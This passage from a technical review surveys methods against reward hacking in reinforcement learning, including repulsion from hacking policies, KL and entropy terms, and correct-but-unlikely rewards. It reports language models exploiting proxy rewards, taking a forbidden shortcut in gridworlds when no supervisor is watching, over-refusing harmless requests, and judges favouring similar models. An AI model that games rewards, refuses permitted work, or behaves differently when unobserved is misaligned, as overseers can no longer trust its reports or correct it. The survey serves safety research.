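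Deng and colleagues' own method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, it then discards any part of an update outside those directions. True reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53, depending on how many directions they allowed. With fewer directions, hacking took longer to appear, but the model had less freedom to learn. They describe the work as preliminary, and the method needs clean examples to define which directions to trust.

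## Penalising similarity to a base policy or a known hack

Most of the safeguards so far depend on something the designer already trusts, such as a good reference policy, clean examples or data free of hacks. Repulsion rewards distance from a chosen reference policy, which need not be trusted. That policy may be the base policy, a saved copy of the learner, the model that oversees the learner, or a policy known to hack.

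### Why move away from a reference

The simplest reason to penalise similarity to a reference policy is that the reference may itself be faulty. Rewarding divergence from it can make its highest-scoring hack rarer, which penalising divergence cannot do.

Training may also lock in the first exploit it finds, because a learner learns only from behaviour it tries. Suppose it discovers an exploit early and soon uses it in 999 episodes out of 1,000. If a better strategy makes up 1% of the remaining episodes, it appears about once in 100,000 episodes, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Penalising similarity to a saved copy of the learner makes the exploit less rewarding, which brings other behaviour back into the training data. Novelty search applies the same idea to everything an agent has done before.

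A third reason to penalise similarity is to make oversight easier. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or train another. If both make the same mistakes, the overseer may approve answers it should reject, so a learner that differs from its overseer might be easier to supervise.

### Shared errors between models and overseers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide the main evidence for this worry. Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, since two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

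similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that are just as accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If both models put 70% probability on the right answer to four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 then gives a similarity of 0.5.

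They tested nine judge models on 39 others, using 8,707 difficult questions that work both as multiple choice and as free text. They calculated the similarity between judge and model from the multiple-choice answers. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a solution. Their marks rose with similarity, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because models similar to a good judge also tend to be more accurate. But after they controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

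Similarity between models also predicted how much one gained from training on another's labels. Goel and colleagues had small models label data for larger ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 75.1%, with larger gains on tasks where the two models' errors differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Some of the gain clearly came from the small model's knowledge. The small model correctly answered some questions that the large model got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model got 42.2% of those questions right.

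They also compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that errors overlapped more as models became more capable. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the similarity figures all come from multiple-choice questions.

This is a reason to want models that err differently, but it is not yet evidence that repulsion would produce them. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlational. To establish a cause, they would need a way to make a model less similar without harming its capabilities, which they call an open problem. A simple penalty on agreement would not solve this, because two models with 90% accuracy are both right on at least 80% of questions. Beyond a certain point, the learner could only reduce its agreement with the overseer by giving wrong answers. The overseer also has the same blind spots whichever model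 it grades, so a learner trained on its verdicts may still find them.

### The premises behind repulsion

As a safeguard against reward hacking, repulsion rests on four premises:

1. Bad behaviour lies near the reference policy.
2. Good behaviour lies farther away.
3. The chosen measure of difference separates the two.
4. Among behaviours far from the reference, the proxy reward favours the good ones.

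If the designer chooses a known hack as the reference policy, bad behaviour lies near the reference by definition, at least for that hack. This is doubtful when the reference is a base policy, because the hacks that Laidlaw and colleagues studied lay in states that the base policies hardly ever reached. For example, penalising similarity to ordinary human driving would encourage a car to park on the on-ramp.

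A bound on reward differences gives a reason to expect good behaviour at some distance from a hack. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true rewards of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. A policy that improves on the hack by 0.3 must therefore be at least 0.3 away from it on this scale. In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any two policies there is some reward function on which they differ by at least half this distance, but that function need not be the true reward, and either policy may be the better one. Distance from a bad policy therefore allows improvement without guaranteeing it, while staying close to a trusted policy does limit how bad the learner can be.

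The choice of divergence measure matters in practice. As seen in the insulin simulator, small differences between doses can hide a large difference in the patient's glucose. In the 2024 version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues also used divergence between policies to detect reward hacking. Divergence between occupancy measures distinguished hacking from acceptable behaviour better than divergence between actions did. Penalising similarity to a known hack by comparing actions may therefore reward changes that have little to do with the hack.

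The weakest premise is that the proxy will rank behaviours correctly when they are far from the base policy, where designers have little evidence of its accuracy. Repulsion from the base policy encourages the learner to move away from it, which loosens the chi-squared bound on true reward. Repulsion from a hack might lead the learner back towards familiar behaviour, but the objective doesn't require this. There are usually far more ways to differ from a hack than to do the task, and the learner still depends on the proxy that rewarded the hack to tell them apart.

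### The objective with its sign flipped

The usual objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy reward. Repulsion adds it instead:

average proxy reward + λ × KL(learner, hack).

To apply this to occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues adjust the reward at every step, using their second network's estimate of the log ratio between the learner's occupancy and the reference policy's. They subtract λ times this estimate from the proxy reward to train the learner towards the reference. When the reference is a hacking policy to train away from, they add the same term instead, so the learner earns a bonus wherever it spends more time than that policy does.

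The flipped sign also changes the kind of solution. With a KL penalty, there is exactly one best policy, and it spreads its probability over every behaviour that the reference shows. With a KL bonus, the best policy may as well do only one thing. This is because KL divergence is convex in the learner's probabilities, which means that a mixture of two policies never scores higher than the better of the two. For a policy that always shows behaviour x, the divergence is ln(1 / hack(x)), so the learner should pick the x with the highest

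proxy reward(x) + λ × ln(1 / hack(x)).

A term that rewards difference from the reference can therefore cause strategy collapse in the learner. Suppose a designer has caught a policy that uses hack A 90% of the time, and nobody has yet noticed another exploit, hack B. The table gives the score of each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share under the hacking policy | Proxy reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
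|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | 90% | 2 | 2.01 | 2.05 | 2.11 |
| Intended | 9% | 1 | 1.24 | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Hack B | 0.9% | 2 | 2.47 | 4.36 | 6.71 |
| Useless | 0.1% | 0 | 0.69 | 3.45 | 6.91 |

Once λ exceeds about 0.43, the intended behaviour outranks hack A, as the designer hoped. But hack B outranks both at every positive λ, and above about 0.91 the useless behaviour ranks first because the hacking policy almost never produces it. If the intended behaviour and hack B swapped shares, the intended behaviour would rank first, but only for λ between about 0.43 and 0.46. The designer cannot use the proxy reward to find that interval.

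The same holds for any measure of distance. The gap between the two scores is

score(B) − score(intended) = [proxy(B) − proxy(intended)] + λ × [distance(B, A) − distance(intended, A)].

The first bracket is positive, since training would otherwise be unlikely to favour hack B. Penalising similarity to hack A can therefore make the intended policy score higher than hack B only if hack B is closer to hack A than the intended policy is. This may be true of close variants, such as two agents that stand in the same bucket and push against different walls, but there is no reason to expect it of an unrelated exploit. The designer can add hack B to the list of policies to avoid once it is detected, but each new hack requires another round of detection and training.

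A further problem with using KL divergence as a bonus is that it can be infinite. A learner could use hack A in 999 of 1,000 episodes, do something the hacking policy never does in the last one, and still receive an infinite bonus. Language models give every token some probability, so their divergences are finite, but they can still be very large. If a model always wrote the same 100-token string, and the reference gave each token a probability of 1 in 100,000, the divergence would be about 1,150. Even with λ at 0.01, the model would gain 11.5 points for what is probably gibberish.

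Designers can cap the bonus. Laidlaw and colleagues limit the second network's contribution even when they train towards a base policy, because it sometimes becomes very large and, without a limit, numerical errors stopped the training. A penalty at least steers the learner away from states where the estimate becomes very large, whereas a bonus would steer it towards them.

Another option is a bounded measure such as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and never exceeds 1. The 2024 version uses a measure of this type in its theory, partly because it is bounded, but Laidlaw and colleagues found it less stable than KL in training. A bounded bonus also stops growing once the two policies no longer overlap, and after that only the proxy reward affects what the learner does.

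### Training away from a known hack

The 2024 version also directly tests repulsion. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a policy on the proxy alone until it hacked, then trained a new policy on the same proxy with a bonus for KL divergence from the hacking policy. They did this for the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato problems, with 14 bonus strengths and five runs of each. They measured divergence between the policies' actions, their occupancies of state-action pairs, and their occupancies of states alone.

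The table shows the median true reward at whichever strength had the highest median, with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets.

| Environment | Safe policy | Hack | Away from hack: actions | Away from hack: state-action occupancy | Away from hack: state occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,265 (112,637) | −1,064 (23,433) | −1,101 (44) | −930 |
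| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −8.06 (4.47) | −5.25 (12.84) | −14.28 (0.40) | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −10,340 (83,919) | −23,145 (108,331) | −177,062 (36,374) | −43,400 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 5.84 (2.88) | 5.59 (0.32) | 5.86 (0.94) | 8.54 |

When Laidlaw and colleagues tested repulsion based on occupancy, the learner earned much more true reward than the hack in all four environments, but in the results they presented, it beat the safe base policy only in traffic. They concluded that repulsion had prevented reward hacking in all four. Their later definition sets the threshold at the base policy's true reward, and by that standard the test doesn't show that repulsion prevented hacking in the other three.

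Repulsion looks better in the table above, which reports the best median at any strength, but many of these medians are unreliable. The median of five runs can look good even if two went badly wrong, and standard deviations in the tens of thousands suggest that some did. Outside traffic, the case for repulsion is strongest in the epidemic. Action-based repulsion reached a median of about −8.4 at two adjacent strengths, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.9, and repulsion based on state-action occupancy did so at one strength, with a standard deviation of 2.8. But at the next strengths on either side, the medians were between −12.9 and −24.6, below the safe policy.

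Repulsion based on state-action occupancy worked well in the traffic environment. At three strengths, it gave medians between −1,066 and −1,086, with standard deviations below 15, which is better than the −1,150 that the chi-squared penalty achieved by keeping the learner close to the safe policy. This is probably because parking on the on-ramp is the only serious exploit the learner can easily find, so once the bonus rules it out, average speed is again a decent guide to commute times.

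Even here, the result depends on the strength of the bonus. At 0.005, the median for state-action occupancy was −1,081, but at 0.01 it was −204,988, more than three times as bad as the hack the learner was supposed to avoid. An excessive penalty for leaving the safe policy does much less damage. At the same strength of 0.01, the three KL penalties in traffic ended between −2,110 and −2,145, slightly better than the safe policy itself. A designer who cannot observe the true reward has to guess the strength of either the bonus or the penalty, which makes repulsion much riskier.

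In the tomato garden, a learner guided only to be different can earn less true reward than the hack. With repulsion based on actions, the median true reward was 0.00 at ten of the 14 strengths, compared with 2.35 for the hack. In these runs, the typical agent escaped the hack but watered nothing.

The insulin figure for action-based repulsion, about −10,300, should be read with particular caution, because a policy trained directly on the true reward reached only −43,400. The figure could be real if direct training stopped well short of the best possible policy, but it could also be an artefact, for example if episodes ended early and so accumulated fewer penalties. The median stayed between −10,340 and −10,589 at ten repulsion strengths spanning a factor of a thousand. A trade-off between proxy reward and distance would normally shift over such a range, so these runs had probably settled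 into one extreme behaviour. The standard deviation was above 80,000 at nine of the ten strengths.

The test also doesn't show that repulsion can replace a trusted policy. According to the general training details, Laidlaw and colleagues started their learners from the safe policy in the traffic, insulin and epidemic environments. If they also did this in the repulsion runs, the learners already had a good policy and only needed to avoid drifting into the hack. The published version omits the experiment and reports only training towards the base policy.

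### Rewarding correct answers that the model finds unlikely

A milder method rewards unusual behaviour only after a check confirms that it is correct. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) introduced it for language models that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and GRPO raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

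They measured success by pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose training multiplies p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, by 1.2. For a problem with p = 1/2, this raises pass@1 from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost 100%. For a problem with p = 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Training therefore has to make rare correct proofs more likely if the model is to solve more problems with many attempts.

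GRPO improved the model's results with up to 16 attempts, but with very many attempts the trained model did worse than the base policy. When He and colleagues compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training, they found that proofs that were already likely usually became more likely, while the least likely almost never did. They call this rank bias and suspect that the optimiser causes it, since the training objective does not favour likely proofs.

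Their remedy ranks the G attempts in a group from the most probable (rank 1) to the least probable (rank G) and changes the reward for a correct one to

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G.

A wrong attempt still gets zero reward, however unusual it is. In a group of four where only the attempt of rank 3 is wrong, ordinary GRPO gives each correct attempt a weight of 0.58. With the new reward, the weights are 0.36 for the most probable correct attempt, 0.52 for the next and 0.83 for the least probable.

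Training can weaken a correct attempt, although He and colleagues say that correctness still decides whether an attempt is strengthened or weakened. In a group of 32 where 31 attempts succeed, the most probable correct proof gets a reward of 0.76, which is below the group's average of about 0.85, so training makes that proof less likely. This may be part of how the method works, because it stops one solution from taking over. The number of different proofs in their run fell and then recovered, whereas under the other variants it only declined.

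The unlikeliness reward produced modest gains. The untrained model solved 7,707 of 9,600 problems with 32 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 during its single pass through them. Adding the unlikeliness reward raised this to 8,023. When each batch of attempts was used for two rounds of updates instead of one, the total was 8,008 without the reward and 8,065 with it, a difference of only 57 problems. Success with one or two attempts fell slightly.

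All of these improved versions included a KL penalty towards the base policy five times as strong as in the ordinary run. On its own, the stronger penalty stopped the decline at large N but improved little on the base policy. The method therefore pulls the learner towards the base policy overall while favouring correct answers that the learner rarely gives.

*CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising only wrong answers improved success at every number of attempts, while reinforcing only correct answers reduced diversity. Penalising wrong answers also pushes the model away from something, in this case the particular failures a checker has identified rather than a whole policy.

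In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train the model directly for the best of K answers instead of adding a rarity bonus. Each answer gets credit according to how much it improves on the others. A rare correct answer gets a lot because the other attempts tend to fail. On five sets of mathematics problems, their method improved pass@256 by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another, compared with an earlier method of the same type.

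The safety of these methods depends on the checker. He and colleagues chose formal proofs because Lean does not accept false ones. With a flawed grader, the unlikeliness reward would reward a rare exploit that the grader accepts as much as a rare correct answer. In a group of 32, the exploit could earn almost a third more than the most common honest solution. Training for the best of K answers has the same weakness, because the highest-scoring answer in a group is often the one the grader has overestimated most.

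### Penalising the hacking part of a reward

A designer can try to isolate the part of a hacking policy's behaviour that makes it a hack, instead of pushing the learner away from everything the policy does. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that have already learned to hack. The method needs the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, but not the reward model the developers used.

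It starts by inferring a reward that would explain the change. A network sees five answers to the same prompt, one from the hacked model and four from the original, and learns to give the highest score to the hacked model's answer. If the hacked model is the optimum of a KL-penalised objective, this score should approximate

inferred reward = β × ln(hacked(x) / original(x)) + a constant for each prompt.

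To penalise this whole reward would be pointless. Starting from the hacked model, with a KL penalty of the same strength β, the best policy is proportional to

hacked(x) × exp(−inferred reward(x) / β),

which is just the original model. Training would undo the hack together with everything useful that the model had learned.

Beigi and colleagues therefore split the inferred reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features at a time, many of which a person can interpret. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. They flag every feature that raises the reward on a small set of known hacked answers and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. They found 22 such features for a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, including ones for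 repetition and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for a model that refused too many harmless requests.

They then retrain the hacked model in one of four ways. The first three use reinforcement learning and either drop the flagged part of the reward, subtract a multiple of it, or cap it. When they drop or subtract it, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the hacked one, so the objective has a definite optimum and doesn't reward unusual behaviour without limit. The fourth uses no further reinforcement learning. It samples several answers from the hacked model and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest corrected reward.

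The methods were tested on three forms of hacking. In one, a known reward model stood in for the true reward. The other two were excessive length and excessive refusal.

| Method | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked model | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Hacking part dropped | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
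| Hacking part subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Hacking part capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Imitation of its own best answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

All four versions did better than a KL penalty on these measures. Dropping the hacking part of the reward achieved about 80% of the gain in true reward that subtracting it did, so most of the benefit came from knowing which part to distrust, and active repulsion added relatively little.

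The imitation results also count against the premise that good behaviour lies far from a hack. Beigi and colleagues note that a model that has learned to hack doesn't do so on every attempt, and they found enough good answers among its samples to recover much of the lost quality. For these models, the designer needed a better way to select from the answers the model already produced, more than a way to make it produce very different ones.

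The inferred reward is not unique, since different rewards can explain the same change in behaviour. Developers can also apply the repair only after they have trained a flawed model. Above all, the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. The features for excessive length and excessive refusal overlapped by only about a tenth, so examples of one hack are unlikely to reveal another. A hack that nobody has recognised therefore stays in the part of the reward that the method treats as clean.

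## Why reward maximisation narrows behaviour, and what entropy bonuses change

Repulsion works against behaviour that a designer can identify. Other forms of diversity pressure reward variety without specifying a policy to avoid. The most common is the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting less predictably. Its effectiveness depends on why training narrows behaviour.

### Why collapse costs nothing

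A policy's average reward is the sum of each behaviour's reward times its probability. This average can't exceed the reward of the best behaviour, so a policy that always repeats a single highest-reward behaviour is optimal. Over many steps, a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state can also be optimal if the agent can see the full state of its surroundings, because it can always take an action with the highest expected future reward.

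When several behaviours tie for the highest average reward, as in the navigation world where reaching any landmark earns the same amount, any mixture of them is also optimal. Maximising average reward therefore allows collapse onto one behaviour but does not require it. Whether collapse happens depends on how training reaches the optimum.

### How small leads grow

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu follow the odds between two outcomes during training. They consider a simple policy that gives each outcome a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes the scores in whichever direction raises average reward fastest. If an outcome's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward, the logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

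p_i × advantage_i − p_j × advantage_j.

Training reinforces an outcome only when the policy produces it, so each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability. Suppose a policy reaches outcome A half the time and outcome B 10% of the time, each for a reward of 1, and otherwise fails and gets 0. Both outcomes have an advantage of 0.4, but A's update is five times as large. A starts out five times as likely as B, but is about 33 times as likely by the time failures have dropped to 1%, and about 100 times as likely when they reach 0.1%.

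Sinha and colleagues' equation supports only a weaker version of their claim that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. Without failures, A and B would both have an advantage of zero and the odds would stop changing. In the idealised calculation, failures never quite disappear, so the odds keep growing, but more and more slowly. The drift also depends on the update rule. Under the natural gradient, another standard rule, the log-odds change in proportion to the difference in reward, so equally rewarded outcomes keep their odds. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes collapse to the update rule, and proposes one that gives actions only a finite amount of reinforcement.

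In practice, training also uses a limited number of samples. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call one consequence "selection bias" in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. If a model attempts a problem 100 times, a correct answer with a 5% probability will almost certainly appear at least once, while one with a 0.1% probability has less than a 10% chance of appearing. A correct answer that never appears earns no reward, so it loses probability as the sampled correct answers gain it.

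They also describe a reinforcement bias, in which correct answers gain probability in proportion to what they had before. This alone doesn't change the ratio between two correct answers. If training doubles both probabilities, 10% and 1% become 20% and 2%. The gap between them widens, but the rare answer becomes less likely relative to the common one only when the samples don't include it.

### What a KL penalty preserves

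GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine how varied the best policy under a KL penalty is. By the closed-form solution, the odds between two answers are

reference odds × exp(difference in reward / β).

If two answers earn the same reward, reference odds of 9 to 1 therefore stay at 9 to 1. If the rarer answer earns 0.1 more, then at β = 0.02 its odds are multiplied by e⁵ ≈ 148, which makes it about 16 times as likely as the other. The two are equally likely only at β ≈ 0.046. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the same gap multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. When rewards rarely tie, as with the scores of a reward model, a weak penalty therefore puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

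Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert errors into correct reasoning and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. They prove that if the reference policy gives every action nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too, and describe this as avoiding mode collapse, another name for strategy collapse.

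Both results follow from the same formula, in which the exponential is never zero. The disagreement is over what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. An answer 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival still has a nonzero probability, consistent with the proof, but no training run will produce it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned full reward if correctly formatted. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. In most of these runs the answer was 1, which the base policy already favoured.

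The runs collapsed more than the formula predicts. They all started from the same model, and both answers earned the same reward, so every run should have ended with the same odds of giving each answer. Instead, some settled on 1 and others on 2. Small leads growing during training explain this better than the shape of the optimum does.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the code for a KL penalty may also fail to optimise the intended objective. Subtracting the usual log-ratio estimate of the divergence from the reward gives the right gradient on average, but adding the estimate directly to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero. The penalty then has no systematic effect at any β and only adds noise, which destabilised several of the paper's training runs. The version that GRPO made popular also has a biased gradient, although training with it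 was stable.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the optimum is varied. They take the good answer that is most likely under the reference policy, and give every other good answer a bonus of β times the log of how many times less likely it is. In the example with odds of 9 to 1 and β = 0.02, the reward for the rarer answer would be 1.044 instead of 1, which makes the two equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both answers about equally often, with no loss of reward. On creative questions, the method produced an average of 4.14 to 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. But diversity measured with embeddings stayed below the untrained model's level.

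The change has the same weakness as the unlikeliness reward when the grader is flawed. If an exploit gets full marks and the reference policy produces it 90 times less often than an honest answer, an ordinary KL penalty keeps the exploit rare, but the modified reward would make it as likely as the honest answer.

### Rewards that are either right or wrong

When a checker only marks answers right or wrong, all correct answers earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base policy with the wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of the correct answers unchanged.

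A real network may not be able to represent this filtered policy exactly. It gives every text some probability, so it can't rule out wrong answers completely, and it can't adjust each text's probability independently. Dymetman illustrates the consequence with five possible answers, the first three of which are correct.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Both wrong answers together | Share correct |
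|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Filtered | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| Varied | 18.6% | 40.9% | 33.5% | 7% | 93% |
| Concentrated | 5% | 5% | 88% | 2% | 98% |

If the network can't represent the filtered policy but can represent the last two, β determines which of them scores higher. The concentrated policy is right 5 percentage points more often, but its KL divergence from the base policy is 1.22, compared with 0.44 for the other, so it scores higher only when β is below about 0.064. Weakening the penalty further gives accuracy even more weight relative to variety, so training may narrow to a few answers that the network can produce reliably. Dymetman suggests a different divergence that rewards the policy for covering all the answers in the filtered policy.

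### Dividing the reward by its frequency

Sinha and colleagues instead remove the factor that amplifies common outcomes. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. They estimate this probability from a group of attempts. If 12 of 16 attempts reach outcome A and 3 reach outcome B, and both outcomes have an original reward of 1, each attempt that reached A earns 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 and each that reached B earns 1 / 0.1875 ≈ 5.3. A lower limit on the estimated probability keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. In theory, the trained model produces each outcome in proportion to its original reward, so equally rewarded outcomes become equally common.

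On HypoSpace, a set of problems with many valid answers, the method increased the share of valid answers that the trained model produced. The share rose from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44% on a task about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures from a top-down view, and from 9.5% to 61% on finding logical rules that fit genetic data. The results depended heavily on the settings. On the first task, the 44% was the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit, and with groups of four the method reached only 18%.

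Giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward limits how far a hack can dominate. If the intended behaviour earns 1, a useless one 0 and a hack 2, the hack gets two thirds of the probability, whereas plain maximisation would give it all. But the limit depends on what the designer counts as one outcome. If the hack has ten variants and each counts as a separate outcome, together they get about 95%.

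### What an entropy bonus adds

The entropy of a policy in a given state measures how unpredictable its next action is:

entropy = −Σ p(action) × ln p(action).

A policy's entropy is zero if it always takes the same action, 0.06 if it chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if both are equally likely. *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (2025) gives the usual objective, which adds α times the entropy to the reward at every step.

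For a single choice, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy picks every option equally often. Equally rewarded options therefore become equally likely, whatever the base policy's odds were. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that small gaps in reward still have the same drastic effect. At α = 0.02, an option that earns 0.1 more than another is still about 148 times as likely.

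The bonus does not distinguish good behaviour from hacks. The table shows the optimal policy for the three behaviours in the last example.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | α = 5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 32.9% | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Useless | 0 | 26.9% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Hack | 2 | 40.2% | 66.5% | 86.7% |

The hack is the most likely behaviour at every α, and the intended behaviour's probability never exceeds one third. A larger bonus reduces hacking only by making the agent act more randomly. With the same three rewards, a KL penalty raised the intended behaviour's probability to 78% because its reference policy rarely hacked. An entropy bonus has no reference policy to distinguish the hack from the intended behaviour. It could still help indirectly, by keeping the agent exploring until it finds a legitimate strategy that earns at least as much proxy reward as the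 hack.

How well an entropy bonus counters collapse depends on which policies the network can represent. *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* (2022) describes a test with four equally good regions of a continuous action space. A policy that draws its actions from a single bell curve, as is common in robotics, covered only one region despite the bonus, and the random starting point determined which one.

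For language models, whether an entropy bonus helps depends on the task. Gai and colleagues found that it improved results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the goal is to reach a target number, often with many possible solutions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the bonus made results worse and an entropy penalty improved them. Their explanation is that when a problem has few correct solutions, extra randomness mostly produces errors. Their own method, like the unlikeliness reward, favours rarity only in correct answers.

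Sinha and colleagues give an example in which an entropy bonus rewards variety in paths instead of outcomes. In a small grid, 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 lead to outcome B, with the same reward for both. A policy that took every path with equal probability would have the highest entropy but reach A five times as often as B. When they trained a policy using GRPO with an entropy bonus, it reached both outcomes early in training but later reached A almost every time. With inverse probability scaling added, it reached both about equally often, although it used only a few of the paths to each.

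### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao's text gridworlds provide the most direct test of whether an entropy bonus prevents hacking. At each step, the model gets the grid, its own symbol, the four allowed moves and a few of its previous steps, then writes out its reasoning and picks a move.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without further training, over 100 episodes in each of nine worlds. In the Absent Supervisor world, taking the forbidden shortcut always lowers the true reward by 30 points, but it lowers the visible reward only if the supervisor is there. They report average rewards instead of hacking rates, but dividing the gap between the two rewards by 30 gives the number of unsupervised shortcuts.

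| Model | Visible reward | True reward | Unsupervised shortcuts per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 45 |

The supervisor is absent about half the time, so all four models took the shortcut in nearly every unsupervised episode. They never saw the reward, so they can't have been pursuing it. They were probably taking the shortest route to what looked like the goal.

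Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in four of the worlds. Every run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 25 and 10, respectively. The gap of about 15 points in each case is what we would expect if the agent took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. This isn't reward hacking by the formal definition, because true reward rose during training, from −56 and −62.5 in the untrained models. But training didn't teach these models to avoid the shortcut.

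Strategies also collapsed in Island Navigation, where visible and true reward are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. This scores poorly but loses less reward than wandering until time runs out, so training reinforced it before the models had learned to reach the goal. The largest model learned the proper route in one run, but not reliably.

Several attempts to fix these failures didn't work. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, and neither did showing the model ten previous steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the models converged on the same strategies as before, except in the one world where they already did well. At 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their rewards swung between large negative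 values.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive a formula for combining a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which may explain why the larger coefficient did so much damage. If the penalty has coefficient β and the bonus has coefficient η, the optimal policy raises the reference policy's probabilities to the power β / (β + η). For β = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the exponent is 1/11. A text that is a million times less likely than another under the base model, but earns the same reward, would then be only about 3.5 times less likely. Since there are vastly more nonsensical texts than sensible ones, the policy would produce mostly nonsense.

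Çağatan and Zhao conclude that only a narrow range separates coefficients that do nothing from coefficients that ruin training. They tried only two values, a factor of ten apart, so an intermediate one might do better. They also attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. That explanation fits the boat race, where sailing laps earns about as much visible reward as stepping back and forth. It fits Absent Supervisor less well, because the shortcut there earns more visible reward than the safe path when nobody is watching. An agent that had explored both would still have a reason to take the shortcut.

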